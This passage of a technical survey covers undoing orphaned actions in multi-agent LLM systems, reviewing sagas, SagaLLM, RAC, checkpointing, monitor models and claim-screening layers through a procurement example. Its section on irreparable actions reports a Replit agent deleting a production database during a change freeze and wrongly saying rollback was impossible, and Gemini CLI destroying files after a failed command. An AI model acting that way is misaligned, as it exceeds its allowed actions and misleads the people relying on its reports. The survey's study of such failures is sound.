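If step 3 of a five-step saga fails, the system must undo steps 2 and 1, but if someone finds an error in step 3 after the saga has finished, it must undo steps 5, 4 and 3. To do that, the system must have kept what it needs to compensate for a finished saga, which CoAgent, for example, does not keep.

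In a 1990 paper on compensating transactions, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz describe compensations ranging from a plain undo to special-purpose transactions designed for one application. The field still had no accepted standard theory when Colombo and Pace surveyed it in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (2013).

Compensation can also be incomplete. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid for a flight but has no trip.

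### What changes with several agents

Suppose a fifth agent, W, has used B's order number to book a crew to unload 120 packs, and W can cancel the crew only while the order exists. If each agent undoes its own actions as soon as it hears of the withdrawal, B may cancel the order before W has cancelled the crew. The agents must therefore compensate for everything that depended on an action before they compensate for the action itself. A single agent can do this by working backwards through its log, but several agents need a shared dependency graph or one log that covers them all.

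An agent that could take an action may not be allowed to reverse it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a runtime for agents, treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorization. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's authority as the unexpired permissions shared by everyone in its chain of delegation. Under that rule, B might have permission to pay at 10:15 but not to cancel at 10:30.

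Before compensating, the agents also have to establish what happened. When the outcome of a payment is unknown, paying again risks a duplicate, assuming success risks an unpaid order, refunding risks returning money that never left, and doing nothing risks leaving the payment in place. The payment service can resolve this by letting agents look up the result, but agents can't count on tools to advertise a way to do so. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that agents can reach through MCP. The protocol's four standard labels cover properties such as whether a tool only reads data, and none describes how to look up an outcome or compensate for an action. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Of the rest, 47.2% had no labels.

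MCP tool labels aren't always reliable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated them into their own reversibility classes, the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools.

A compensation can set off more work downstream, because other agents react to it as they would to any other action. If B cancels the whole order, the company is short of 1,200 units again, so P may place another order and N may warn customers about a delay. Pausing the affected agents until the compensation is complete prevents some of these reactions, but also stops the agents' other work. The cancellation also depends on the operator's correction. If that correction turned out to be wrong and a pack did hold 10 units, the cancellation would itself be an orphaned action.

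### Cancelling an order that has shipped

Suppose the supplier's own agent reacts to B's order as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:15 | B pays for 120 packs |
| 10:18 | The supplier's agent reserves 120 packs |
| 10:20 | It books a truck |
| 10:24 | It sees that stock is low and orders more from the manufacturer |
| 10:27 | The truck leaves |
| 10:30 | The buyer's operator finds the error |

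A saga would undo these events in reverse order: recall the truck, cancel the manufacturer's order, cancel the truck booking, release the reserved packs and refund the payment. The buyer's operator can only ask for these steps. The supplier has little reason to refund the payment while the packs are on their way to the buyer, so it will probably want them back first.

Cancelling the whole order is also a poor goal, because the company needs 12 of the 120 packs and would have to wait for a second delivery. The operator can do better by keeping 12 and returning 108.

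Returning the surplus may still cost more than it saves. Let *c* be the price of a pack, *r* the share of the price that the supplier refunds, *v* what a surplus pack is worth to the company if it keeps it, and *f* the cost of transport back. Returning the packs is worthwhile if

108 × (*rc* − *v*) > *f*

Suppose a pack costs $200, the supplier refunds 85% of the price ($170), and transport costs $2,000. If the company could eventually use a surplus pack and values it at $120, returning all 108 gains $5,400 before transport, so it should return them. If it values a pack at $160, the gain is only $1,080, which is less than the transport cost, so it should keep them. An agent could do this calculation, but the value of a surplus pack depends on storage space and future sales, which B probably knows nothing about.

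Neither choice cancels the supplier's order from the manufacturer. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation, where an agent withdraws its own action but an outsider's reaction to it remains. None of the six agent systems they reviewed controls such reactions. The supplier might cancel its order from the manufacturer if someone told it why B's order was wrong, but the buyer has no log that would show the supplier's order exists.

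### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system keeps three kinds of record:

- **Application state:** the objects the agents work on, such as bookings, with snapshots.
- **Operation state:** each operation's inputs, outputs and time, the model's reasons for it, and how to reverse it.
- **Dependency state:** a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions.

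A language model turns the task description into a workflow. It defines one agent for each operation and a second agent to compensate for that operation. The system then checks the workflow's structure, the task's constraints and the compensations, and revises the workflow until it passes.

While the workflow runs, a separate validation agent checks each operation's inputs and output. If the output passes, the system commits the result and registers the compensation. If it fails, a coordinator uses the graph to find the affected operations and runs their compensations in reverse order of dependence. The validation agent then checks the resulting state, and the system replans the affected part of the workflow.

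In Chang and Geng's travel example, a compensation can lead to further work. Cancelling a flight releases the seat and restores the budget, but it also makes the hotel and train agents reconsider their bookings. An earlier version of the paper includes the cancellation fee in the flight's compensation, so cancelling does not restore the traveller's exact original position.

SagaLLM tested its approach in March 2025 on four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding. In one of them, a traffic accident near the airport triples travel times at 1:00 PM. DeepSeek R1 produced a plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1:05, although under the original schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions, which should prevent this kind of mistake.

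The tests offer little evidence about orphaned actions. The agents only wrote schedules, so there were no real bookings or payments to reverse, and the disruptions were announced to them rather than discovered later as errors. Chang and Geng describe how SagaLLM handles the problems but give no success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, though less precise.

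### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent's planning alone and add a recovery layer around its tools. RAC logs each tool call before it starts, then adds the result or the error. When a call fails, RAC tries it again if the problem looks temporary, and then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it rolls back the completed calls:

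1. It rebuilds the order of the calls from the log.
2. It goes through them so that each call comes before the calls it depended on.
3. For each call, it looks up the compensating tool and takes the necessary details from the log, such as a booking's confirmation number.
4. It runs the compensation. If this fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user.

RAC then adds an account of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the bookings still existed.

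To choose a compensation, RAC first looks for one the developer has specified, then for one in the tool's own definition, such as "cancel_flight" for a flight-booking tool. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model for one.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on customer-service tasks and on planning problems, including those used for SagaLLM. They also added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the first, machines break down temporarily while an agent schedules jobs on them. In the second, they break down for good. In the group booking, an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the numbers of successful runs were:

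| Problem | LangGraph agent | LangGraph agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The group booking problem comes closest to involving an orphaned action, because the agent has to undo bookings that succeeded. The results list 15 compensations for RAC on this problem, although only two bookings needed cancelling. With GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the problem in all three runs.

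Perera and colleagues tested a modified version of SagaLLM because the published code didn't work for them. They wrote to Chang and Geng, received no reply and repaired the code themselves. When they removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds, this version responded to a permanent breakdown by replanning ten times. It used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

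RAC would need changes to handle errors found late. It normally starts a rollback when a tool fails, but B's payment didn't fail. Developers can write prompts that check for errors in meaning, but such a prompt would have to catch the wrong pack size when everyone involved had missed it. RAC also rolls back everything in its log, including correct actions from before the error.

### When the compensation is wrong

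Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the workflow's code, choose each compensation and find the details that the compensation needs. A mistake in any of these steps can do new damage. For example, a compensation with the wrong confirmation number could cancel another customer's flight.

SagaLLM partly addresses this problem by checking the compensations before the workflow starts and checking the state again after they run. But a language model also does much of the checking, and it may share the first model's misunderstanding. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of the compensation code to future work.

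The objection also applies to RAC when nobody has specified a compensation, and in most of its tests the model chose the compensation itself. Perera and colleagues also ran a version with hand-written compensations on the two breakdown problems, and both versions succeeded every time. They report no such comparison for the group booking, so the tests don't show whether hand-written compensations are more reliable.

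*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) relies entirely on hand-written rules. For each tool that changes something, a person records whether it has an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under certain conditions, a compensation with some loss, or no remedy. The system uses these rules to derive a sequence of steps that should undo a proposed action, and scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. The rules are easier to inspect than a model's reasoning, but Kang and colleagues point out that the people who write them can be wrong and that a derived sequence doesn't prove recovery will succeed.

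RAC can also miss actions that need undoing, because it treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because an error message for every harmless action, such as printing text, would interfere with normal use. But if B's payment service offered no refund tool, RAC would leave the payment in place and could still report a successful rollback. *MemTX* handles this case better by recording the action as an unrepaired "leaked" effect.

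### When nothing can undo the action

When an action can't be undone, the people it affects may still be able to limit the harm if someone tells them about it. Suppose agent N emails a customer's password to a stranger. Asking the stranger to delete the email achieves little, but the customer can change the password. A useful disclosure therefore goes to the person at risk as well as the recipient, and explains what happened, what remains in effect and what the person at risk can do.

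To know whom to tell, the operator needs a record that leads from the withdrawn message to the action. In *Always-On Agents*, a recovery handle leads from a stored memory to its effects. The survey also recommends a link in the other direction, from every outside effect to the records that justified it. For B's payment, the entry might look like this after the operator has negotiated with the supplier:

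| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Payment to the supplier for 120 packs, 10:15 |
| Reason | P's 10:14 instruction, which relied on R's 10:12 answer |
| Withdrawn message | R's 10:12 answer |
| Current effect | 12 packs kept, 108 awaiting return, refund pending |
| People informed | Supplier, accounts department |
| Decision made by | Operator |

The entry has to survive the agents' rollback, and people have to update it as the situation changes. *MemTX* gives each tool a fixed reversibility label, which can't reflect a refund that was possible in the morning but has settled by the afternoon.

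Someone also has to decide whether an action is beyond repair, and the agent that made the mistake may be a poor judge. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

In another case, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, but the command failed. It continued as if the folder existed and moved a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it looked for the files in the missing folder. Vanlightly concludes that the false assumption behind a mistake can also spoil the repair, and that recovery may need outside controls and sometimes a person. That person needs backups and logs that don't depend on the agent's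 account.

Each incident involved only one agent. Neither Vanlightly nor the papers on compensation describe a real case from 2025 or 2026 in which one agent's error led another to act on the outside world before anyone found the error. Such a case could be hard to recognize, because without a record linking the payment to R's message, an investigator would see only that B had bought ten times too much and would probably blame B.

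## Limiting the spread before an error is found

R's mistake reached P after one minute and B paid after four, so there was little time to notice it. Agents can still prepare for such errors by taking well-timed checkpoints, which shorten the rollback, and by holding payments and emails until someone has checked the work behind them, which leaves less to repair.

### Coordinated checkpoints

The rollback in the running example went back to 10:00 because R and P had timed their checkpoints separately. If agents save their checkpoints in rounds instead, the latest set always forms a recovery line. In the simplest method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a coordinator asks every process to save. Each process stops, waits for messages already in transit to arrive, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back. When all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the checkpoints permanent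 and resume. If one agent is partway through a long tool call, the others must wait.

Chandy and Lamport's 1985 method coordinates checkpoints without pausing the processes. The process that starts the round saves its state, then sends a checkpoint request to all the others before it sends anything else. Each of the others saves its state when it first receives a request, then passes the request on before sending any other message. As long as messages between any two processes arrive in the order they were sent, no checkpoint can record receiving a message that the sender's checkpoint doesn't record sending.

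In the running example, P could start a round with its 10:07 checkpoint. R would receive the request before P's 10:08 question, so R's checkpoint would not include the question. After the error, the agents would return to 10:07 instead of 10:00, and N's email would not have to be undone because the saved states would include both the email and the message that prompted it. B could skip the round. Under a rule that Koo and Toueg published in 1987, a process needs to save only if it has communicated with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint.

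The main disadvantage is slow output, because the processes must complete a new round before anything leaves the system. N would have had to wait for one before emailing the customer at 10:06.

### Checkpoints forced by incoming messages

Agents can also save checkpoints on their own schedules, adding an extra one whenever an incoming message could make an earlier checkpoint useless. Russell's 1980 rule requires a process that has sent anything since its last checkpoint to save another before accepting a message. A 1984 method by Briatico and others numbers the checkpoints and attaches the sender's current number to every message. If that number is higher than the receiver's own, the receiver saves a checkpoint with that number before processing the message. Checkpoints with the same number are then consistent with each other.

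Suppose all four agents start at number 0. P's 10:07 checkpoint is number 1, and its question carries that number, so R saves its own checkpoint 1 before reading the question. R's regular 10:09 checkpoint is number 2. R's answer therefore makes P save a checkpoint at 10:12 before reading it, and P's instruction makes B save one at 10:14 before reading it.

After the error, R returns to 10:09, P to just before it read the answer, and B to just before it read the instruction. N does not roll back. This approach is nearly as precise as replaying each agent's log and requires three extra checkpoints. R's forced checkpoint at 10:08 is unnecessary for this error, but R can't predict that when the question arrives.

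### Conversations

Randell's remedy for the domino effect is called a conversation. Each process in a group saves a checkpoint as it enters the conversation. Inside, the processes may exchange messages only with one another. They can leave only together, after their work passes an acceptance test. If any of them detects an error, they all return to their entry checkpoints and try a different method.

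Suppose R and P enter a conversation at 10:08, before P asks its question. P can't instruct B until both have passed the test, which reads the pack size from the supplier's page and compares the order with the company's needs. An order for 120 packs of 100 comes to 12,000 units, ten times too many, so the test fails and R and P return to their states at 10:08. B never receives an instruction, so there is no payment to recover.

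If the test misses the error, the entry checkpoints still limit the later rollback, provided the agents have kept them. The four agents would restart from these points:

| Method | R | P | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Coordinated round at 10:07 | 10:07 | 10:07 | 10:07 | 10:07 |
| Numbered, forced checkpoints | 10:09 | 10:12 | 10:14 | No rollback |
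| Conversation whose test missed the error | 10:08 | 10:08 | 10:00 | No rollback |

The members of a conversation have to wait for the slowest one, and an agent that never reaches the test keeps the rest inside. Information can also leak through shared state. If R writes its wrong pack size in the product table during the conversation, N can read it. *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004) describes a successor to the conversation, the coordinated atomic action, in which shared objects must prevent "smuggling" of information in or out. N would then be unable to see R's entry until the group had passed its test.

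### A consistent checkpoint can contain the error

Apart from the acceptance test, these methods take no account of what the messages say, so a consistent set of checkpoints saved after R's mistake still contains it. Coordinated checkpointing can even make a late discovery worse. Each process normally keeps only its latest permanent checkpoint, because nobody needs an older one after a crash. With a round every five minutes, the agents would delete the clean 10:10 set at 10:15, and by 10:30 every remaining checkpoint would come from after the mistake. To recover from an error found after a delay *D*, with a round every *T* minutes, they would have to keep up to

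⌈*D*/*T*⌉ + 1

sets, which is five for a delay of 19 minutes.

Randell notes that whether a domino effect can occur depends critically on what the designers assume about validation. If R and P could be sure that everything they had exchanged by 10:07 was correct, they would never have to roll back past 10:07. Checkpoints can't provide that assurance, so someone has to check the messages.

### Checks at the handoff

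Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) say an ideal check relies only on what the system is supposed to deliver and is independent of the system itself. Otherwise, a single fault may affect both the work and the check. Real checks can enforce only "acceptability", a lower standard than correctness. Their example of a stock-control program suits R well. The program can't protect itself against valid but incorrect data, so it can't ensure that its records match the actual stock.

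One of their techniques, the reversal check, works backwards from a result to the input. To check R's answer, the checker multiplies the number of packs by the pack size, which should give the 1,200 units the company needs. If the checker uses R's pack size, it gets 120 × 10 = 1,200 and approves the order. If it reads the supplier's page itself, it gets 120 × 100 = 12,000 and rejects the order. Only the second check is independent of R's mistake, and even that independence is limited if the checker is a similar model that might misread the page in the same way.

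Randell and colleagues recommend checking results immediately before they leave the system. Earlier checks save wasted work but don't replace the final one. They also point out that people soon notice and fix a faulty check that raises false alarms, while one that misses errors can go unnoticed.

A check can also run while the downstream agents carry on. In *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a monitor model read each agent's output in parallel and triggered a rollback if it found a problem. With the small model Qwen3-8B as both worker and monitor, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 69.9 to 74.2. The average time on the maths benchmark rose from 15.6 to 22.7 seconds, but was 15.0 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor. The tasks produced only text and code, so a late rollback did little harm. If B made a payment while the monitor was still reading, a rollback would come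 too late to stop the payment.

### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads through a group of agents and tested a check on the messages between them. In their model, an agent adopts a claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*. Then

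*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product covers the agents whose output agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picks it up from at least one of the others. *β* is the chance of picking it up from one agent that holds it, and *δ* is the chance of dropping it.

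While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth if

*βρ* > *δ*

where *ρ*, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network's links feed back into one another. For four agents, *ρ* is 3 in a mesh, where everyone reads everyone else, and about 1.7 in a star, where workers communicate through a central agent. In a one-way chain it is 0. By this condition a chain can never amplify an error, yet a claim can still pass down a chain and reach every agent in it. The condition is therefore a poor safety test for pipelines, because it shows whether a claim can keep circulating and says little about how far it travels in one pass.

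Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks with three or four agents each: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. They put an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. Although the teams included agents with reviewing roles, in five of the frameworks every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in LangChain 89.2% had. An error that arises naturally might spread less, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions.

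In the stars, a claim that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker had an adoption rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. P is the central agent in the running example, so a check on the messages P accepts would protect B and N as well.

### Blocking and releasing claims

To limit this spread, Xie and colleagues placed a layer of software between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a lineage graph, which records where earlier claims came from and which ones the layer has confirmed. It then labels each new claim:

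| Label | Relation to confirmed claims | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Follows from them | Release and record as confirmed |
| Red | Contradicts them | Block and return to the sender with the evidence |
| Yellow | Neither | Hold, then follow the chosen policy |

The lightest policy forwards yellow claims with a warning that they are uncertain. The balanced policy verifies yellow claims from influential agents, such as the center of a star, and the strict policy verifies all yellow claims. Verification combines a search for evidence with a language model's judgment. If a sender keeps resubmitting a rejected claim, the layer eventually drops the claim and lets the rest of the message through so the work doesn't stall.

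They tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with inserted false claims, some of them worded to look trustworthy. The averages were:

| Method | Final output free of the claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per usable, clean output | Time per usable, clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Layer, lightest policy | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
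| Layer, balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Layer, strict policy | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

A competing guard that judged whole messages kept the bad claim out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of outputs were both free of it and usable. Blocking an entire message because of one bad claim often stopped the task.

In a separate comparison, only 2.2% of outputs stayed clean with no defense. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, 3.1% stayed clean, and the runs used almost five times as many tokens. Detection therefore achieved very little unless the software also acted on it. The strict policy reduced the share of agents holding the claim at the end from 80% to 4% in LangGraph and from 76% to 8% in AutoGen. In both cases, the fitted *βρ* remained slightly above *δ*, so by the model's condition the claim could still spread, but more slowly.

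Results varied, and in one LangGraph test the lightest policy kept only 58% of outputs clean. The verifier also had a knowledge base the experimenters had built, and an operator may not have one that covers the relevant facts. R's "120 packs" would probably start as a yellow claim, because no confirmed fact contradicts it, and the lightest policy would pass it to P with a warning. To label it red, the verifier would need to know the supplier's true pack size and redo R's division.

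### Provisional work

Downstream agents can keep working during a check if they treat the message as provisional output, which they may use but its sender may still withdraw. P could use R's answer in its plan, and B could fill in the payment details without submitting them. If the check fails, the agents discard their drafts, and nobody outside has to return anything.

Message logging has a similar rule. In one version that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a process may use a message before the log is safely stored, but must finish logging before communicating with another process or the outside world. Provisional work among agents is looser because several agents may use the unsettled message, so each must treat its own output as provisional too.

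Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets conditions under which early work is safe to discard. Fareed's method starts a downstream step before the upstream one has finished, using a guess at its output. In the case of R's answer, the output already exists and the open question is whether it will stand. The same conditions apply, because in both cases the downstream work may have to go. A step may start early if it meets at least one of them:

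- **It has no side effects.** Examples are writing text and looking up data.
- **Repeating it replaces the first result.** If P records the quantity under a fixed order number, a corrected entry overwrites the 120.
- **Its outside effect waits behind a commit barrier.** An email stays in a queue, or a payment stays unsubmitted, until the check succeeds.

An immediate email or card charge meets none of these conditions, so Fareed forbids starting it early, however likely the guess is to be right. CoAgent and REVISE, described in earlier sections, have similar barriers. In CoAgent, a tool that has no inverse must wait for earlier agents to commit, and REVISE holds back a step's outside effects until a final check.

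The second condition is less safe when several agents share data. The corrected entry replaces the 120 in the table, but another agent may already have read the 120 and acted on it. The entry should therefore stay private or be labeled provisional.

If a step is safe to discard, a wrong start wastes only computation. At the setting that most favors speed, Fareed's rule is to start early when

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*

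where *p* is the chance that the work will be useful, *L* is the value of the time saved and *C* is the cost of the computation. If the time is worth $0.50 and the computation costs $0.20, starting early is worthwhile when *p* is at least 29%. The formula has no term for the damage from a mistaken payment, which is why the conditions have to come first.

### Committing results in order

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does a lot of provisional work but still finalizes the results in order. It serves a single coding agent, which may wait minutes for a test to finish. During the wait, one model guesses the agent's next tool calls, and the system runs them in private copies of the workspace. A second model predicts what each call will return so the first can keep guessing.

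The system then goes through the results in the order of the agent's steps. A result becomes visible only after all the earlier ones have, and only if it passes four checks:

1. The agent has now asked for exactly this call.
2. The files and other data that the call read have not changed.
3. The recorded output is intact and in the tool's standard form.
4. The system can still apply the call's changes to the workspace.

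If a check fails, the system discards the private copy and any work built on it, then runs the call normally. If a call passes but its predicted output was wrong, the system keeps the real output and discards only the later guesses that relied on the prediction. The system never runs a call early if its effects are irreversible or the software can't trace its reads.

Only about 42% of the early calls passed, but the agent still worked about 1.3 times as fast on each of three benchmarks. On 100 software-repair tasks, it solved an average of 41.7% both with and without the system. Yu, Huang and colleagues audited 4,010 checks and found no wrongly accepted results, so the rate of wrong acceptances is below 0.075% at the 95% confidence level. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, and the system caught or avoided all of them.

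Among several agents, the dependency graph would put R's answer first, then P's instruction, then B's payment. But TomasuLLM's four checks only compare an early result with what the agent would have got by taking one step at a time, so if the agent misreads a pack size, the error passes all of them.

### When an external action is safe to release

For an external action *a*, let Dep(*a*) be the set of all messages and steps from which a path in the dependency graph leads to *a*, and call an item settled if nobody will withdraw it later. Any message that could orphan *a* is in Dep(*a*). If everything in that set is settled, no later withdrawal can orphan *a*. If even one item is unsettled, its withdrawal might. The release rule is therefore:

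release *a* only if settled(*x*) for every *x* ∈ Dep(*a*)

B can't apply this rule by looking only at P's instruction, because the error is one message further back. The agents could attach to each message a list of the unsettled items it depends on. P's instruction would then list R's answer, and B would hold the payment until every listed item was settled. Elnozahy and colleagues report a similar trade-off for ordinary processes, where passing on indirect dependencies adds overhead in normal operation but allows faster output.

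A sender may withdraw a message because it was wrong, or because a rollback returned the sender to a state before it sent the message, as happened to P's true message to N in the classical rollback. A message is therefore settled only if its content has been accepted and it is part of a saved state that no later rollback will undo. Well-timed checkpoints help with the second requirement but not the first.

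Small error rates add up when an action has many dependencies. Suppose an action depends on ten upstream messages, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error that the checks missed. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A rate of 2% undetected errors per message is plausible for a fairly good check. If 7% of messages contain errors and the check catches 72% of them, the share that GPT-4o caught at the first stage of Singh and Pawar's pipeline, roughly 2% of messages contain errors that it misses. B's payment depends on four messages, so the chance that at least one contains an undetected error is about 8%. To reduce that chance to 1% for ten messages, the rate per message would have to fall to about 0.1%.

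An action based on a wrong message is not always wrong itself, because some errors don't change what the agent does. The messages may also share a source, so their errors tend to occur together. If an agent relies on ten messages and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could range from 2%, if all ten are always wrong together, to 20%, if no two are ever wrong at once.

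### Why "settled" is a judgment

After a crash, a record is settled if it is in safe storage, which is a matter of fact. No such test can show that R understood the supplier's page, so agents have to treat a message as settled once it has passed the checks the operator has chosen to rely on. Randell similarly treats a system's failure as a judgment that another system makes, or could make, about what it did.

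That decision can be wrong. In the example with ten messages, 18% of the actions rest on an error even though all the upstream work has passed its checks. The release rule prevents orphaned actions only when the checks are right, so the agents still need their dependency records after they release an action. The decision can also apply to part of a message. If a checker has confirmed the stock level in R's report but not the delivery date, an order for more units could go ahead while a promise to a customer waits.

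An action that waits for messages to settle has to wait for the slowest check behind it, so delays add up much as errors do. If each of ten checks has an independent 5% chance of running late, about 40% of actions will be late. While B holds a payment, the supplier may raise the price or sell the stock to someone else, and other agents' drafts may go out of date. A false alarm causes the same delay without preventing an error. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the work. If B had held its payment until 10:29 and nobody had looked at the supplier's page, B would still have paid for 120 packs.
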